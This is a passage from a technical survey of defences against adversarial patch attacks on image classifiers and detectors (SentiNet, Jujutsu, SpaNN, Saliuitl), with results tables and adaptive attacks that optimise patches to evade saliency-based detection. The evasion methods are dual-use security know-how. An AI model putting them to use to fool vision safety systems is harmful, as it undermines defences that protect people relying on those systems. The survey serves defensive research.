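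The entropy of printed text is harder to predict. Crisp black letters on white have only two pixel values, so their entropy is at most 1 bit, like the checkerboard's. When small letters are photographed from a distance, blur turns their edges into many shades of grey and raises the entropy. Jedi may therefore flag a sign at one distance but not at another.

Jing and colleagues argue that PAD works better on complicated backgrounds because neighbouring areas of the same texture remain related. This is plausible for a wall that gradually darkens, but less obvious for gravel, where two adjacent windows can have the same mix of greys even though the pixels in one don't help to predict the corresponding pixels in the other. Their results on clean INRIA images suggest that the later steps remove most such errors in ordinary photographs of people.

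Posters, stickers and printed T-shirts are harder for PAD because they fit its description of a patch. For example, the brick wall around a poster doesn't help predict the picture on it. Captions, logos and the time stamp on a security video also differ from the scene in compression history if software added them afterwards. None of the tests of PAD, PatchBlock or STRAP-ViT described here uses harmless prints as a control, so the results don't show how often such things cause errors.

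The harm from blacking out the wrong object depends on what the system is built to detect. Blacking out a poster behind a pedestrian doesn't affect a person detector's ability to find the pedestrian. But a traffic sign is also a flat printed object designed to stand out from its surroundings, and a sign reader can't read a sign that has been blacked out. PAD can make this worse by removing a whole outlined region when only half of it looked suspicious.

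Jedi-detect avoids some of these false alarms because it checks whether removing the region changes the model's output. Covering an irrelevant poster doesn't change the output, so Jedi-detect raises no alarm. It would still report an attack if the region were the traffic sign, because covering the sign changes the output.

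## Locating a patch by saliency and testing it on other images: SentiNet

In a clean image, the region that most influences a classifier's prediction is usually the predicted object. A saliency map therefore highlights a region whether or not the image contains a patch. A defence that removes the highlighted region may remove the subject of a clean image as well as the patch from an attacked one.

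### Digital watermarking

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, proposed a defence that uses saliency to find a patch and black it out. He compares the patch to a watermark that the attacker has stamped on the picture, hence the title. The program computes a saliency map for the predicted class by guided backpropagation, a variant of the model gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. It selects the pixels above a threshold, fills small gaps, drops regions below a minimum area and blacks out the remaining regions. Hayes expected this to leave most clean images intact, because the influential pixels in a natural picture are more scattered than those in a patch.

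Hayes tested the defence on 400 ImageNet images with the classifier VGG-19. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the defence undid. For the last column, he gave the program the patch's true location and let it fill the area from the surrounding pixels.

| Patch area | LaVAN, targeted | Toaster patch | Toaster patch, location known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
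| 5% | 93.4 | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| 10% | 67.2 | 53.8 | 88.7 |
| 25% | 15.3 | 9.0 | 66.2 |

The defence works well on small patches and almost never on the largest. The patch hides part of the scene, which explains only some of the failures, since the classifier recovered on two-thirds of the images when the program was given the patch's location. The saliency mask, or the black area it leaves behind, must account for most of the rest.

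Weak attacks also caused trouble, with a recovery rate of only 63% against untargeted LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image. These attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so they leave a fainter signal on the saliency map than attacks that continue until the classifier's confidence is high.

On clean images, the defence spoiled 12% of the predictions and lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. Naseer and colleagues found a larger loss with Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, where accuracy on clean images fell from 75.61% to 52.77%. The defended classifier did better, at 67.70%, on images with a 42-pixel LaVAN patch. Naseer and colleagues explain that the saliency map highlights the patch when there is one and the object itself when there isn't. The patches' border positions also helped accuracy under attack.

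With those figures, watermarking raises accuracy by 56.7 percentage points on attacked images and lowers it by 22.8 on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of all images contain a patch. For LGS at λ = 2.3, the threshold is about 7%. Both thresholds assume an attacker who ignores the defence, but Chiang and colleagues broke watermarking with BPDA.

### How SentiNet finds a suspicious region

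*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) also starts from a saliency map, but it treats the highlighted region as a possible patch and tests it by pasting it onto other images. It needs no training and no examples of patches.

SentiNet first looks for other classes that may be in the image. It divides the picture into many overlapping segments with selective search, an algorithm that groups pixels by the patterns and edges typical of natural scenes. It then runs the classifier on each segment and keeps the two most confident classes other than the one predicted for the whole image. For a photograph of a dog with a toaster patch, the original prediction is "toaster", and one of the two other classes should be "dog".

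SentiNet then makes a saliency map for each of these classes, using a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU( Σ αₖAₖ )

Here y is the classifier's raw score for the chosen class, and Aₖ is the k-th feature map in one of the last layers. The first sum runs over all Z positions (i, j) in the grid, so αₖ is the average amount by which the score would rise if pattern k appeared slightly more strongly. The second sum adds up the feature maps, each weighted by its αₖ. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, because those positions probably belong to other classes.

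Suppose a network has one feature map for chrome and another for fur, and their weights for "toaster" are 0.5 and −0.2. If the patch has activations of 8 and 1, its total is 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. The dog has activations of 1 and 9, so its total is −1.3, which ReLU sets to 0. A piece of background with activations of 1 and 0 has a total of 0.5.

SentiNet keeps the positions whose values are at least 15% of the map's maximum. In the example the cut-off is 0.57, so only the patch remains. Selvaraju and colleagues used the same 15% when they drew boxes around objects. A single cut-off can't suit every image, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues later built SpaNN, which tries many cut-offs.

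The region for "toaster" may still include part of the dog, so SentiNet subtracts the region for "dog" from it, and does the same with the other proposed class. In Chou and colleagues' example of a face-recognition network, the map covered both the attacker's mark and the person's face until they subtracted the other classes. SentiNet also keeps the original region in case the subtraction removes too much, so it has up to three candidates to test.

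### Testing the region on other images

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean hold-out images and counts how many of them the classifier now assigns to the suspicious class. A universal toaster patch should make the classifier label most of these images "toaster", while an ordinary region, such as a dog's ear, should change few of the labels.

Relying only on the number of hold-out images that fool the classifier would cause false alarms for large objects. If a dog fills half of a clean photograph, the salient region may also cover half the frame. Pasting that region onto another image hides what was underneath and leaves little visible except the dog. The dog can then change the classifier's prediction on nearly every hold-out image, as a patch would.

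SentiNet distinguishes the two cases by repeating the test with an inert pattern, usually random noise, cut to the shape of the region. It records the classifier's average confidence on the 100 altered images. Confidence should be low when the noise has the shape of the large dog, because it hides the objects underneath, and high when the noise has the shape of a small patch, because most of each picture stays visible. A region is suspicious if it changes many of the classifier's answers but an inert pattern of the same shape leaves confidence high.

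For example, a region that changes 80 answers out of 100 may be harmless if the inert pattern lowers average confidence to 20%, but would be suspicious if confidence stayed at 80%.

SentiNet sets its detection threshold by plotting the two scores for a sample of clean images. It divides one axis into intervals, takes the highest point in each and fits a curve through those points. Some clean images still lie beyond the curve, and their distances from it set the tolerance. SentiNet flags a new image if its point lies beyond the curve by more than that tolerance. The defender doesn't need to guess what an attack will look like, because the curve depends only on clean images.

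### Detection results

Chou and colleagues pasted Brown's toaster patch at random positions on 400 ImageNet images. The patch fooled VGG-16, the classifier under test, on 338 of them, and SentiNet flagged 333 of those 338 (98.5%). The false positive rate was 4.8%. The detection rate excludes the 62 failed attacks. SentiNet's design makes it unlikely to catch these unless the patch works on other images.

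With two toaster patches per image, the attack fooled the classifier 369 times, and SentiNet missed one of them. SentiNet's mask covered substantial parts of both patches in 97.4% of cases.

The patch covered about 25% of the image, which makes it easier to find on a coarse map. Chou and colleagues give no detection rates for much smaller patches such as LaVAN. Hayes's defence undid only 9% of attacks with a toaster patch covering 25% of the image, but SentiNet's task is easier because it doesn't have to restore the right label. Chen and colleagues, whose Jujutsu outperformed SentiNet in their own tests, say SentiNet can't locate patches reliably.

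Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana, alone and next to a printed patch. Without a defence, VGG-16 recognised the banana in all 610 clean frames and misclassified all 541 patched frames. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the patched frames and accepted 90.2% of the clean ones, which leaves about 34 missed attacks and 60 false alarms. A majority vote over ten frames at a time removed these errors. The test shows that SentiNet can detect a patch that has been printed and filmed, but frames of a single banana are far less informative than the same number of different scenes.

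Two further tests used classifiers that an attacker had tampered with so that a particular mark would trigger a chosen answer. On a face-recognition network with altered weights, SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks and raised one false alarm on 400 clean images. It did worse on a road-sign reader trained on poisoned images, detecting 114 of 134 attacks (85%) and raising false alarms on 13.1% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the sign reader's coarser 12 × 12 saliency map, whose mask tends to include areas unrelated to the attack.

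Grad-CAM can be unusable when a classifier's last feature maps are too coarse. In VGG-16 these maps are 14 × 14, so on a 224-pixel image each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) rebuilt SentiNet for two small traffic-sign classifiers whose last feature maps were only 4 × 4, so each cell covered a sixteenth of the image, three times the area of a LaVAN patch. They found the resulting masks unusable and switched to XRAI, a saliency method that grows regions at the full resolution of the input. Checking the size of the last feature maps before using SentiNet would show whether Grad-CAM is likely to be precise enough.

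### Running time

Chou and colleagues give SentiNet's running time as about 2.5 seconds per image. Selective search takes about 2 seconds and Grad-CAM takes 0.4 seconds on a Tesla K80 graphics card, which leaves only 0.1 seconds for running the classifier on the altered hold-out images. In their own software this step took about 2.5 seconds, so the system as built needed nearly 5 seconds per image.

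They justify the lower figure with the speed of a plain run of VGG-16, and assume that a batch of images takes no longer than a single image. This is optimistic because each candidate region requires 100 images with the region and 100 with the inert pattern, so three candidates require 600.

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that even 2.5 seconds is too slow for a moving car, though they consider it acceptable for face recognition. They could have replaced selective search with a neural network that segments an image in 0.02 seconds. They didn't because earlier work had shown that an attacker can control the position and size of the segments such a network produces.

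### Can a universal patch avoid the saliency map?

If Grad-CAM misses the patch, SentiNet transplants the wrong region and doesn't detect the attack. Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker can't exploit this without ruining the patch. A universal patch has to outweigh the contents of many different images, and Grad-CAM measures how strongly each region affects the classifier's prediction. Making the patch less salient should therefore also make it less effective on other images.

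SentiNet tests the argument by attacking Grad-CAM in several ways. Faint changes to the whole image could reproduce a chosen saliency map almost exactly, but a patch attacker can't change the whole image. When the changes were limited to the top left corner and designed to move the highlighted area to the bottom right, it stayed near the corner. In another test, gradually altering a working patch shrank the highlighted area, but the patch fooled the classifier less and less often.

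In the most demanding test, Chou and colleagues optimised patches from the start both to fool the classifier and to reduce the Grad-CAM signal, trying a range of weightings between the two aims. For each weighting, they made 40 patches by Brown's method and pasted every patch on 100 images. At the best weighting, the patches achieved both aims about 10% of the time.

This is good evidence that the two aims conflict, but 10% is not SentiNet's failure rate against an adaptive attacker. Chou and colleagues counted a patch as hidden if the Grad-CAM region covered less than half of it, and they didn't run the transplant test on these images. Part of a patch may be enough to fool the classifier on the hold-out images, so SentiNet might still have caught some of the hidden patches. On the other hand, the 10% is an average over 40 patches, and an attacker would use the best one. A better optimisation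 method might also find patches that this one missed.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, obtained much better results for the attacker. They normalised the Grad-CAM map so that it added up to 1, then minimised

loss = cross-entropy for the target class + λ × (share of the map that falls on the patch)

Cross-entropy is low when the classifier is confident in the target class, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the patch. The patches measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or 8.2% of the area, and sat in a fixed corner. An even map would therefore place 8.2% of its total on the patch. The table compares ordinary and hidden image-specific patches on three classifiers, in percent.

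| Classifier | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: share of map | Hidden: success | Hidden: share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98 | 76.26 | 77.88 | 6.80 |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 61.9 | 90.3 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9 | 71.3 | 93.6 | 5.3 |

Hiding the patch lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG-19 and by 10 or less on the other two networks. These patches don't contradict Chou and colleagues, whose claim covers only universal patches. But Subramanya and colleagues also made universal patches for each of the 20 classes in Pascal VOC and tested them on images outside the training data. They attacked a classifier trained specifically to produce better Grad-CAM maps.

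The hidden universal patches received between 0% and 3.7% of the Grad-CAM map. Their success rate averaged 93.6% over the 20 classes, and only the "cow" patch fell below 84%, at 34.3%. Two ordinary universal patches, for "bus" and "potted plant", also received almost none of the map, though they weren't designed to be hidden. A patch can evidently work on many images without standing out in Grad-CAM.

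Brown's method optimises a patch to work at many positions, angles and sizes, whereas Subramanya and colleagues needed theirs to work only in one corner of a digital image. The extra demands on Brown's patch may make it harder to hide from a saliency map. Subramanya and colleagues did not run SentiNet, but it uses Grad-CAM to choose which region to transplant, and a mask based on the Grad-CAM maps for their patches would probably miss most of the patch. The claim that saliency and universality can't be separated is therefore too strong for digital patches at a known position. Chou and colleagues' result is still more relevant to printed patches that have to work from many viewpoints.

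Moving the highlighted area to a different part of the image proved harder than hiding the patch. Subramanya and colleagues placed a patch at the top left and optimised it so that the saliency map would highlight the top right. The top right's share of the highlighting rose from 1.65% to 7.57%, but the patch still received 14.99%, so the map became more even without showing a convincing decoy. The attack succeeded 83.5% of the time.

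A defender can recover some of the signal with another saliency method. Subramanya and colleagues tried one that slides a small black square over the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. Patches optimised only against Grad-CAM received 31.59% of that map, compared with 80.44% for ordinary patches. That is still nearly four times their share of the area, so a check with both methods might find them. An attacker who knows about the second method could add it to the loss, although the test doesn't show how much that would weaken the attack.

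Patches that hide objects from object detectors pose the same problem. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes a method that recognises such patches partly by their Grad-CAM signal. It classified 96 of 100 images correctly, and all four errors were missed attacks. Its designers then wrote an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a patch to lower its Grad-CAM score while keeping the object hidden. They warn that their method may fail against attackers who do this.

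### Attacks that the transplant test can miss

Chou and colleagues did not test image-specific patches, which they list as a possible weakness because such patches may not work on the hold-out images. They suggest examining the network's internal activity as well as its final label, in case a transplanted patch disturbs the network without changing the label. SentiNet is therefore better suited to a camera that may see a printed, reusable patch than to a website where an attacker can prepare a new patch for every file.

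Chou and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could use several separate regions that work only in combination. The two toaster patches don't settle this, since each was a universal patch on its own. Hayes's results suggest that splitting up the attack could be effective. When he scattered the altered pixels across the whole image, still changing only 2% of the image's pixels, watermarking's recovery rate fell from 98% to 4.6%. But scattered pixels are no longer a patch in the usual sense, and such an attack would be hard to carry out with stickers.

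Large, semi-transparent patches did evade SentiNet. Chou and colleagues varied the size and transparency of a patch and found that patches covering more than about 35% of the image could fall below the detection curve while still fooling the classifier about 90% of the time. This happens because an inert noise pattern of that size hides so much of each hold-out image that the classifier's confidence drops, just as it does when the salient region is a large dog.

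Chou and colleagues question whether this should count as a failure, since a large enough picture of a real toaster would also change the classifier's answer. Their argument is reasonable for an opaque picture that hides the scene, but less convincing for a semi-transparent one, because a person can still see the scene behind it and would expect the classifier to recognise that scene.

Lovisotto and colleagues produced a similar effect with a projector. They shone an optimised pattern over an entire stop sign so that classifiers would no longer recognise it. Their version of SentiNet, which used XRAI in place of Grad-CAM, missed more than 95% of the attacked frames, even though they had not optimised the pattern against SentiNet. The pattern evaded detection because it covered the whole sign, so its scores in the transplant test resembled those of an ordinary large object. At 120 lux, about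 as dim as dusk, the pattern fooled both sign classifiers in practically every frame, but at a brighter 600 lux it fooled one of them in only 12.79% of frames.

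## Faster transplant tests and several patches at once: Jujutsu and its successors

Jujutsu, a defence that Chen and colleagues first released in 2021, pastes a suspicious region onto two hold-out images, while SentiNet uses 100. It is meant for universal, targeted patches, which should produce the same wrong label on almost any picture. Two defences from 2025, SpaNN and Saliuitl, examine activity inside the model instead of using a transplant test, partly so that they can handle several patches at once.

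### How Jujutsu tests a region

Jujutsu starts with the basic saliency map for the predicted class, which consists of derivatives of the class score. Such maps are noisy, because the derivative can jump when the image changes only slightly. Jujutsu reduces the noise with a method called SmoothGrad, which computes

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the basic map, and the sum runs over n copies of the image x, each with its own random noise. Suppose a background pixel has derivatives of 0.9, −0.7, 0.8 and −0.6 on four copies, and a patch pixel has 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The background pixel looks more important on the first copy alone, but its average over all four is 0.1, while the patch pixel's is 0.5.

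Isolated bright spots can remain after SmoothGrad, so Jujutsu then replaces each value in the map with the average of the 51 × 51 square around it. If one pixel in a square has the value 1 and the rest are 0, the average is about 0.0004, while the middle of a patch with values around 0.2 stays near 0.2. In a test with patches covering 10% of the image, this step raised the detection rate from 91.93% to 98.35%.

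Next, Jujutsu draws a box 102 pixels wide around the highest remaining value. The box covers about 20% of a 224 × 224 image. A patch that covers 7% of the image is about 59 pixels wide, so it can fit inside the box even if the peak is some way from the patch's centre.

Jujutsu pastes the contents of the box onto two pictures drawn at random from a set of 1,000 hold-out images. It places them over the least salient part of each picture, which is unlikely to contain the main object, so it mostly doesn't need the inert patterns that SentiNet needs. When Chen and colleagues pasted the box in a random position instead, the false positive rate rose from 1.55% to 2.9%.

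Jujutsu raises an alarm only if the classifier gives both altered hold-out images the same label as the original image. Adding hold-out images reduces false alarms but lets more patches through. In one ImageNet test, a single hold-out image gave a detection rate of 98.79% and a false positive rate of 4.78%. With two, the figures were 97.58% and 1.76%, and with three they were 96.40% and 0.82%.

### Cancelling false alarms by inpainting

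Those false positive rates were measured with a second check for small objects, which can fit entirely inside the box. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the box held a whole Chihuahua from a clean photograph. Pasting the dog onto a picture of a wading bird made the classifier output "Chihuahua", so the transplant test wrongly flagged the dog as a patch.

After an alarm, Jujutsu therefore masks some or all of the box and uses a generative network trained to complete pictures to fill the gap. If the classifier now gives a different label, Jujutsu keeps the alarm and outputs the new label. If the label stays the same, Jujutsu cancels the alarm. Masking the whole box lowered the average false positive rate from 3.33% to 0.71% and hardly affected detection.

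Masking less of the box preserves more of a clean image, but it can leave enough of a patch for the attack to still work, and Jujutsu then cancels a correct alarm. When Jujutsu masked only 25% of the box, its final detection rate fell to 19% on Places365, a collection of scenes, and to 22% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

### Detection results

Chen and colleagues tested square patches covering 5%, 6% and 7% of the image. Jujutsu detected 95.93% of attacks before the inpainting check, averaged over four datasets and the three patch sizes. The table gives the results, in percent, for the smallest and largest patches. CelebA contains faces, which the classifier had to match to 307 people.

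| Images | Attack success, 5% patch | Detected, 5% patch | Detected, 7% patch | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 94.06 | 93.37 | 99.74 | 3.81–4.24 |
| ImageNette | 98.36 | 99.88 | 100.00 | 8.11–9.18 |
| CelebA | 83.22 | 69.09 | 99.10 | 0.00 |
| Places365 | 97.11 | 98.97 | 98.93 | 0.46–0.57 |

Chen and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image that receives the attacker's target label, so these detection rates appear to leave out failed attacks. The false positives are more common on pictures of objects because the box can contain an entire object, whereas it usually contains only part of a face or a room.

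The weak result on CelebA follows from the rule that both hold-out images must take the label. The 5% patch worked on about 83% of pictures. If it works equally often on hold-out images, and independently on each, it changes the labels of both in 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of cases, which matches the measured detection rate. On the other datasets, Jujutsu did somewhat better than this calculation predicts, perhaps because the patch works better in the positions Jujutsu chooses.

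Chen and colleagues left very small patches out of these tests because they found them too weak to work as universal patches. On CelebA, using a 4% patch lowered the attack's success rate by more than 45%. A LaVAN patch made for one image can be much smaller, so the results don't apply to it.

The physical test used two videos of a mobile phone, one with a printed copy of Brown's patch beside it and one without. Each video had about 430 frames. The patch fooled the classifier in 80% of the frames in its video. When Jujutsu masked half the box, it detected 95.91% of these successful attacks, missing about 14, and raised false alarms on 2.99% of the clean frames, or about 13.

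The researchers enlarged the box to 142 pixels for this test, about 40% of the image, because the printed patch looked larger in the video than the digital ones. In practice, a defender wouldn't know the patch's size in advance, and choosing a large box to be safe can make the defense considerably worse. On ImageNet, increasing the box from 102 to 122 pixels raised the false positive rate from 1.66% to 7.82% and lowered robust accuracy from 78.69% to 63.13%.

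### Comparison with SentiNet and LGS

Chen and colleagues ran SentiNet and LGS themselves on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. The table averages the results over the three patch sizes, and Jujutsu masks the whole box in these results.

| Defence | Detection rate | Robust accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 73.04 | not applicable | 7.66 |
| LGS | not applicable | 53.86 | 12.14 |
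| Jujutsu | 96.89 | 77.47 | 1.74 |

They say SentiNet misses attacks because it subtracts the saliency maps of other classes. If the patch lies where two maps overlap, this subtraction removes it from the region before testing. They attribute the false alarms to pasting regions at random positions, where a region can cover the main object.

The patches were also much smaller than the one in SentiNet's original test, which covered about 25% of the image. ResNet-50's last feature maps measure 7 × 7 on a 224-pixel image, so each cell is 32 pixels wide and a 5% patch spans fewer than two cells in each direction. The coarse map, as well as the subtraction, may therefore have reduced SentiNet's accuracy.

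According to Chen and colleagues, LGS missed patches whose gradients didn't stand out after rescaling, and it smoothed natural detail in clean images. LGS doesn't flag images as attacked, so its "false positives" are presumably clean images whose labels changed after smoothing. Chen and colleagues used the published LGS settings, although Chiang and colleagues found that LGS needs careful tuning.

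The comparison also favours Jujutsu because Chen and colleagues chose its box, averaging window and number of hold-out images after measuring their effect on ImageNet attacks, whereas SentiNet sets its threshold from clean images only. The gap in detection rates is still large enough that Jujutsu is probably the better choice against universal patches of this size, but 73% is not a reliable estimate of SentiNet's general detection rate.

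They also tried STRIP, a method for finding triggers in tampered networks by blending the whole suspicious image with other pictures. It detected only about 6% of the attacks because blending usually stopped the patch from working, so a transplant test needs to move the patch with its pixels intact.

Jujutsu took 346 milliseconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 5.56 for the classifier alone. SmoothGrad, using 15 noisy copies of each image, accounted for 340 of those milliseconds. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues give 50 copies as the normal number, which would take over a second at the same speed. They estimate a faster saliency method could cut the total to 5.93 milliseconds, but they didn't build that version.

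### Evading the saliency map

As with SentiNet, an attacker can try to hide the patch from the saliency map. Chen and colleagues optimised a patch to maximise

log Pr(target class) − β × (sum of the squared saliency values under the patch)

where β sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. To improve such a patch, the optimiser has to know how the saliency changes when a pixel changes, which is a derivative of a derivative. Networks built from ReLU units give no useful answer, because their output consists of many flat or evenly sloping pieces and the slope doesn't change within a piece. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, much as BPDA replaces a non-differentiable defence.

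The average attack success rate was 99% for ordinary patches on undefended models and 4.9% for these patches against Jujutsu. Chen and colleagues explain the drop much as Chou and colleagues did for SentiNet, saying that the attacker's goal of influencing the model conflicts with the goal of keeping the patch hidden.

The attack took about 18 days to generate a single patch for Places365, even though the researchers had reduced the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad from 50 to 5. They estimate that the full version would have taken about 540 days. They checked that five copies still revealed the salient regions, so the reduction probably did little harm.

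Other choices may have weakened the attack more. It used 200 training images, while the ordinary patches used 2,000. Chen and colleagues don't report how well an ordinary patch would do with only 200, so some of the drop could come from the smaller training set. They tried only four values of β. The penalty also pushes all saliency under the patch towards zero, although the attacker only needs some other part of the image to have higher average saliency.

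The universal patches that Subramanya and colleagues hid from Grad-CAM mostly kept working, although each had to work in only one corner. This is a good reason to doubt that a patch must lose almost all its effectiveness to hide from a saliency map. The 4.9% shows that this particular attack failed, but a better-trained one might succeed.

The attacker could also use a patch that works less often, without manipulating the saliency map. By the simple calculation that fits CelebA, a patch that fools the classifier on 60% of images would change the predictions on both hold-out images only 36% of the time. It would therefore evade Jujutsu on 0.6 × 0.64 = 38% of all images, compared with about 2% for a patch that works 99% of the time.

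Another of Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests partly supports this. They optimised patches to keep working after Jujutsu had masked half of their pixels. On ImageNet, the patch fooled the undefended classifier 76.8% of the time, and 23.5% of the attacks went undetected. That is still a substantial loss, though smaller than the 41% the calculation predicts. Averaged over the four datasets, these patches succeeded 48% of the time against Jujutsu with half of the box masked. When Jujutsu masked the whole box, they still succeeded 22% of the time, over four times as often as the patches designed to hide from the saliency map.

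### Attacks outside Jujutsu's reach

Jujutsu detects a patch when the transplanted region causes the same wrong label on every hold-out image. An untargeted patch may cause different wrong labels, such as "wolf" for a dog and "bowl" for a cup, and so could fool the classifier on both images without being detected.

Chen and colleagues tried to adapt Jujutsu by skipping the transplant test and repairing the most salient region of every image. This method located the patch in over 68% of attacked images, and robust accuracy was 55.15%. However, the false positive rate rose to 44%, because the most salient region of a clean image is often its subject.

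Like SentiNet, Jujutsu can miss an image-specific patch, even a targeted one. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker doesn't know the exact image in advance.

Jujutsu copes better with several patches when each one works on its own. Chen and colleagues repeated the test and repair until transplanting the most salient region no longer changed the predictions for the hold-out images. This version detected 96.16% of attacks with two patches and 96.78% with three. Robust accuracy fell from 73.11% to 46.98% because the generative network had to fill in more of the picture. Patches that work only in combination would probably escape detection, because Jujutsu transplants one region at a time.

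### SpaNN: many thresholds instead of one

SpaNN flags attacks without checking whether a region changes any label, so it can in principle catch untargeted and image-specific patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues built it around activity in the model's first convolutional layer, which responds to simple patterns such as edges. "Saliency" here means strong activity in that layer, which SpaNN measures without computing derivatives.

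SpaNN sums the layer's channels into a single map. For each of 20 fractions from 0 to 0.95, it marks every position whose value reaches that fraction of the map's maximum. A clustering algorithm then groups adjacent marked positions and discards very small groups. At each threshold, SpaNN records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network turns the resulting 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

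The pattern across thresholds can help reveal a patch because a patch can raise the maximum activity. Suppose the maximum in a clean scene is 40. A threshold set at half the maximum is 20, and much of the scene may exceed it. If a patch raises the maximum to 100, the threshold becomes 50, and only the patch exceeds it. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that the number of marked positions falls at lower thresholds in attacked images than in clean ones. This can happen with one patch or four, so SpaNN doesn't require the number of patches in advance.

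The tests that produced the Jedi-detect results above also compared SpaNN with a detector based on Themis, an earlier defence that looks for a single dense window of activity and checks whether covering it changes the model's output. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Images | Patches | SpaNN | SpaNN, attack failed | Themis | Themis, attack failed |
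|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 96.66 | 96.35 | 97.66 | 59.20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 96.64 | 96.64 | 63.90 | 58.45 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 97.33 | 97.65 | 57.79 | 62.18 |
| INRIA | 1 | 90.15 | 92.12 | 87.88 | 81.76 |
| INRIA | 2 | 95.08 | 95.81 | 92.62 | 90.53 |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 1 | 86.13 | 84.78 | 80.45 | 74.97 |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 2 | 91.15 | 89.00 | 83.52 | 77.87 |

Themis was slightly better on single ImageNet patches, but its accuracy fell to 63.90% with two, probably because covering one patch leaves the other working. SpaNN detected failed attacks about as well as successful ones, so it could warn an operator that somebody is trying out patches. The accuracies are for each detector's best setting, so a setting chosen before the test might do worse.

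SpaNN must be trained separately for each model and type of image, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues call its main limitation. For ImageNet, they trained it on 2% of the 50,000 validation images, with one patch on each attacked copy. They also trained a version on clean images alone, using random numbers in place of the measurements from attacks. On ImageNet with one patch, this version was 93.78% accurate, compared with 96.62% for the ordinary one. On Pascal VOC with a naturalistic hiding patch, its accuracy was only 71.74%. Training on clean images alone therefore looks useful for some models, but it isn't yet a reliable substitute for training with attacked images.

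In the adaptive test, the attacker minimised a weighted sum of the usual hiding loss and SpaNN's score. Byrd Victorica and colleagues made five patches for each of seven weights, up to 0.95, and tested them on INRIA. Giving more weight to evasion lowered SpaNN's detection rate, but the patches' ability to hide people fell even faster.

The test covers only single patches on one object detector. SpaNN marks positions and groups them into clusters, and the results of these steps change in jumps, so its score has no ordinary derivative that an attacker could trace back to the pixels. Byrd Victorica and colleagues don't explain how their attack approximated this derivative. A poor approximation could make SpaNN look stronger than it is, as happened with LGS.

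### Saliuitl: repair after an alarm

*Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), by the same three researchers, adds a repair stage to this kind of detector. If the detector raises no alarm, the model's original answer stands, so most clean images avoid both the extra computation and the risk of damage from repair.

After raising an alarm, Saliuitl goes through the thresholds from highest to lowest. At each one, it takes the clusters of active positions, finds the matching pixels and fills them in from their surroundings. The mask starts with the most active spots and grows as the threshold falls, so it can cover any number of patches of any shape. For a classifier, Saliuitl stops as soon as the label changes. For an object detector, it adds any newly found objects and continues. In both cases, it stops once the mask would cover half the image.

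When Saliuitl defends a classifier, it keeps erasing parts of a flagged image until the label changes or it runs out of thresholds or permitted area. Jujutsu instead cancels the alarm if the label stays the same after the repair. If Saliuitl flags a clean image and erasing changes the label, the new label will usually be wrong, so Saliuitl depends on its detector not to flag clean images.

The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for which each defence recovered the original output and, in brackets, the percentage of clean images it spoiled.

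| Images and patches | Saliuitl | PAD | Jedi | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one | 88.69 (0.71) | 88.38 (20.73) | 81.00 (9.90) | 92.86 (0.39) |
| ImageNet, two | 85.35 (0.61) | 86.20 (19.96) | 67.47 (10.78) | 17.86 (0.51) |
| ImageNet, four | 84.36 (0.86) | 82.20 (19.61) | 60.27 (9.23) | 9.50 (0.67) |
| ImageNet, triangular | 50.65 (6.12) | 51.65 (46.07) | 41.98 (33.34) | 44.23 (4.97) |
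| INRIA, one | 59.09 (1.52) | 31.82 (30.30) | 30.30 (45.45) | 22.73 (0.00) |

PAD recovered about as many ImageNet predictions as Saliuitl but made many more predictions on clean images wrong. Themis, which had the advantage of knowing the maximum patch size, performed best against one patch but failed against several, as in the detection tests.

Triangular patches were difficult for every defence in the table. Saliuitl makes no assumptions about patch shape, but its performance still dropped on triangles. Victorica and colleagues suggest that the square filters in convolutional networks may explain the drop.

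Object Seeker, a defence that runs the object detector on many partly covered copies of each image, had a recovery rate of 65.15% on INRIA with one patch and spoiled no clean images. But running the detector this way also produced many duplicate boxes and false detections. Saliuitl did better on average precision, which penalises these errors.

The INRIA percentages come from few images. The hiding patch worked on 66 of the 288 test photographs (about 23%), and Saliuitl recovered 39 of those and spoiled one clean prediction. Victorica and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold separately for each attack and adjusted the other defences for their best results. Tuning all the defences makes the comparison fairer, but all the figures are probably better than a defender would get from a threshold chosen beforehand.

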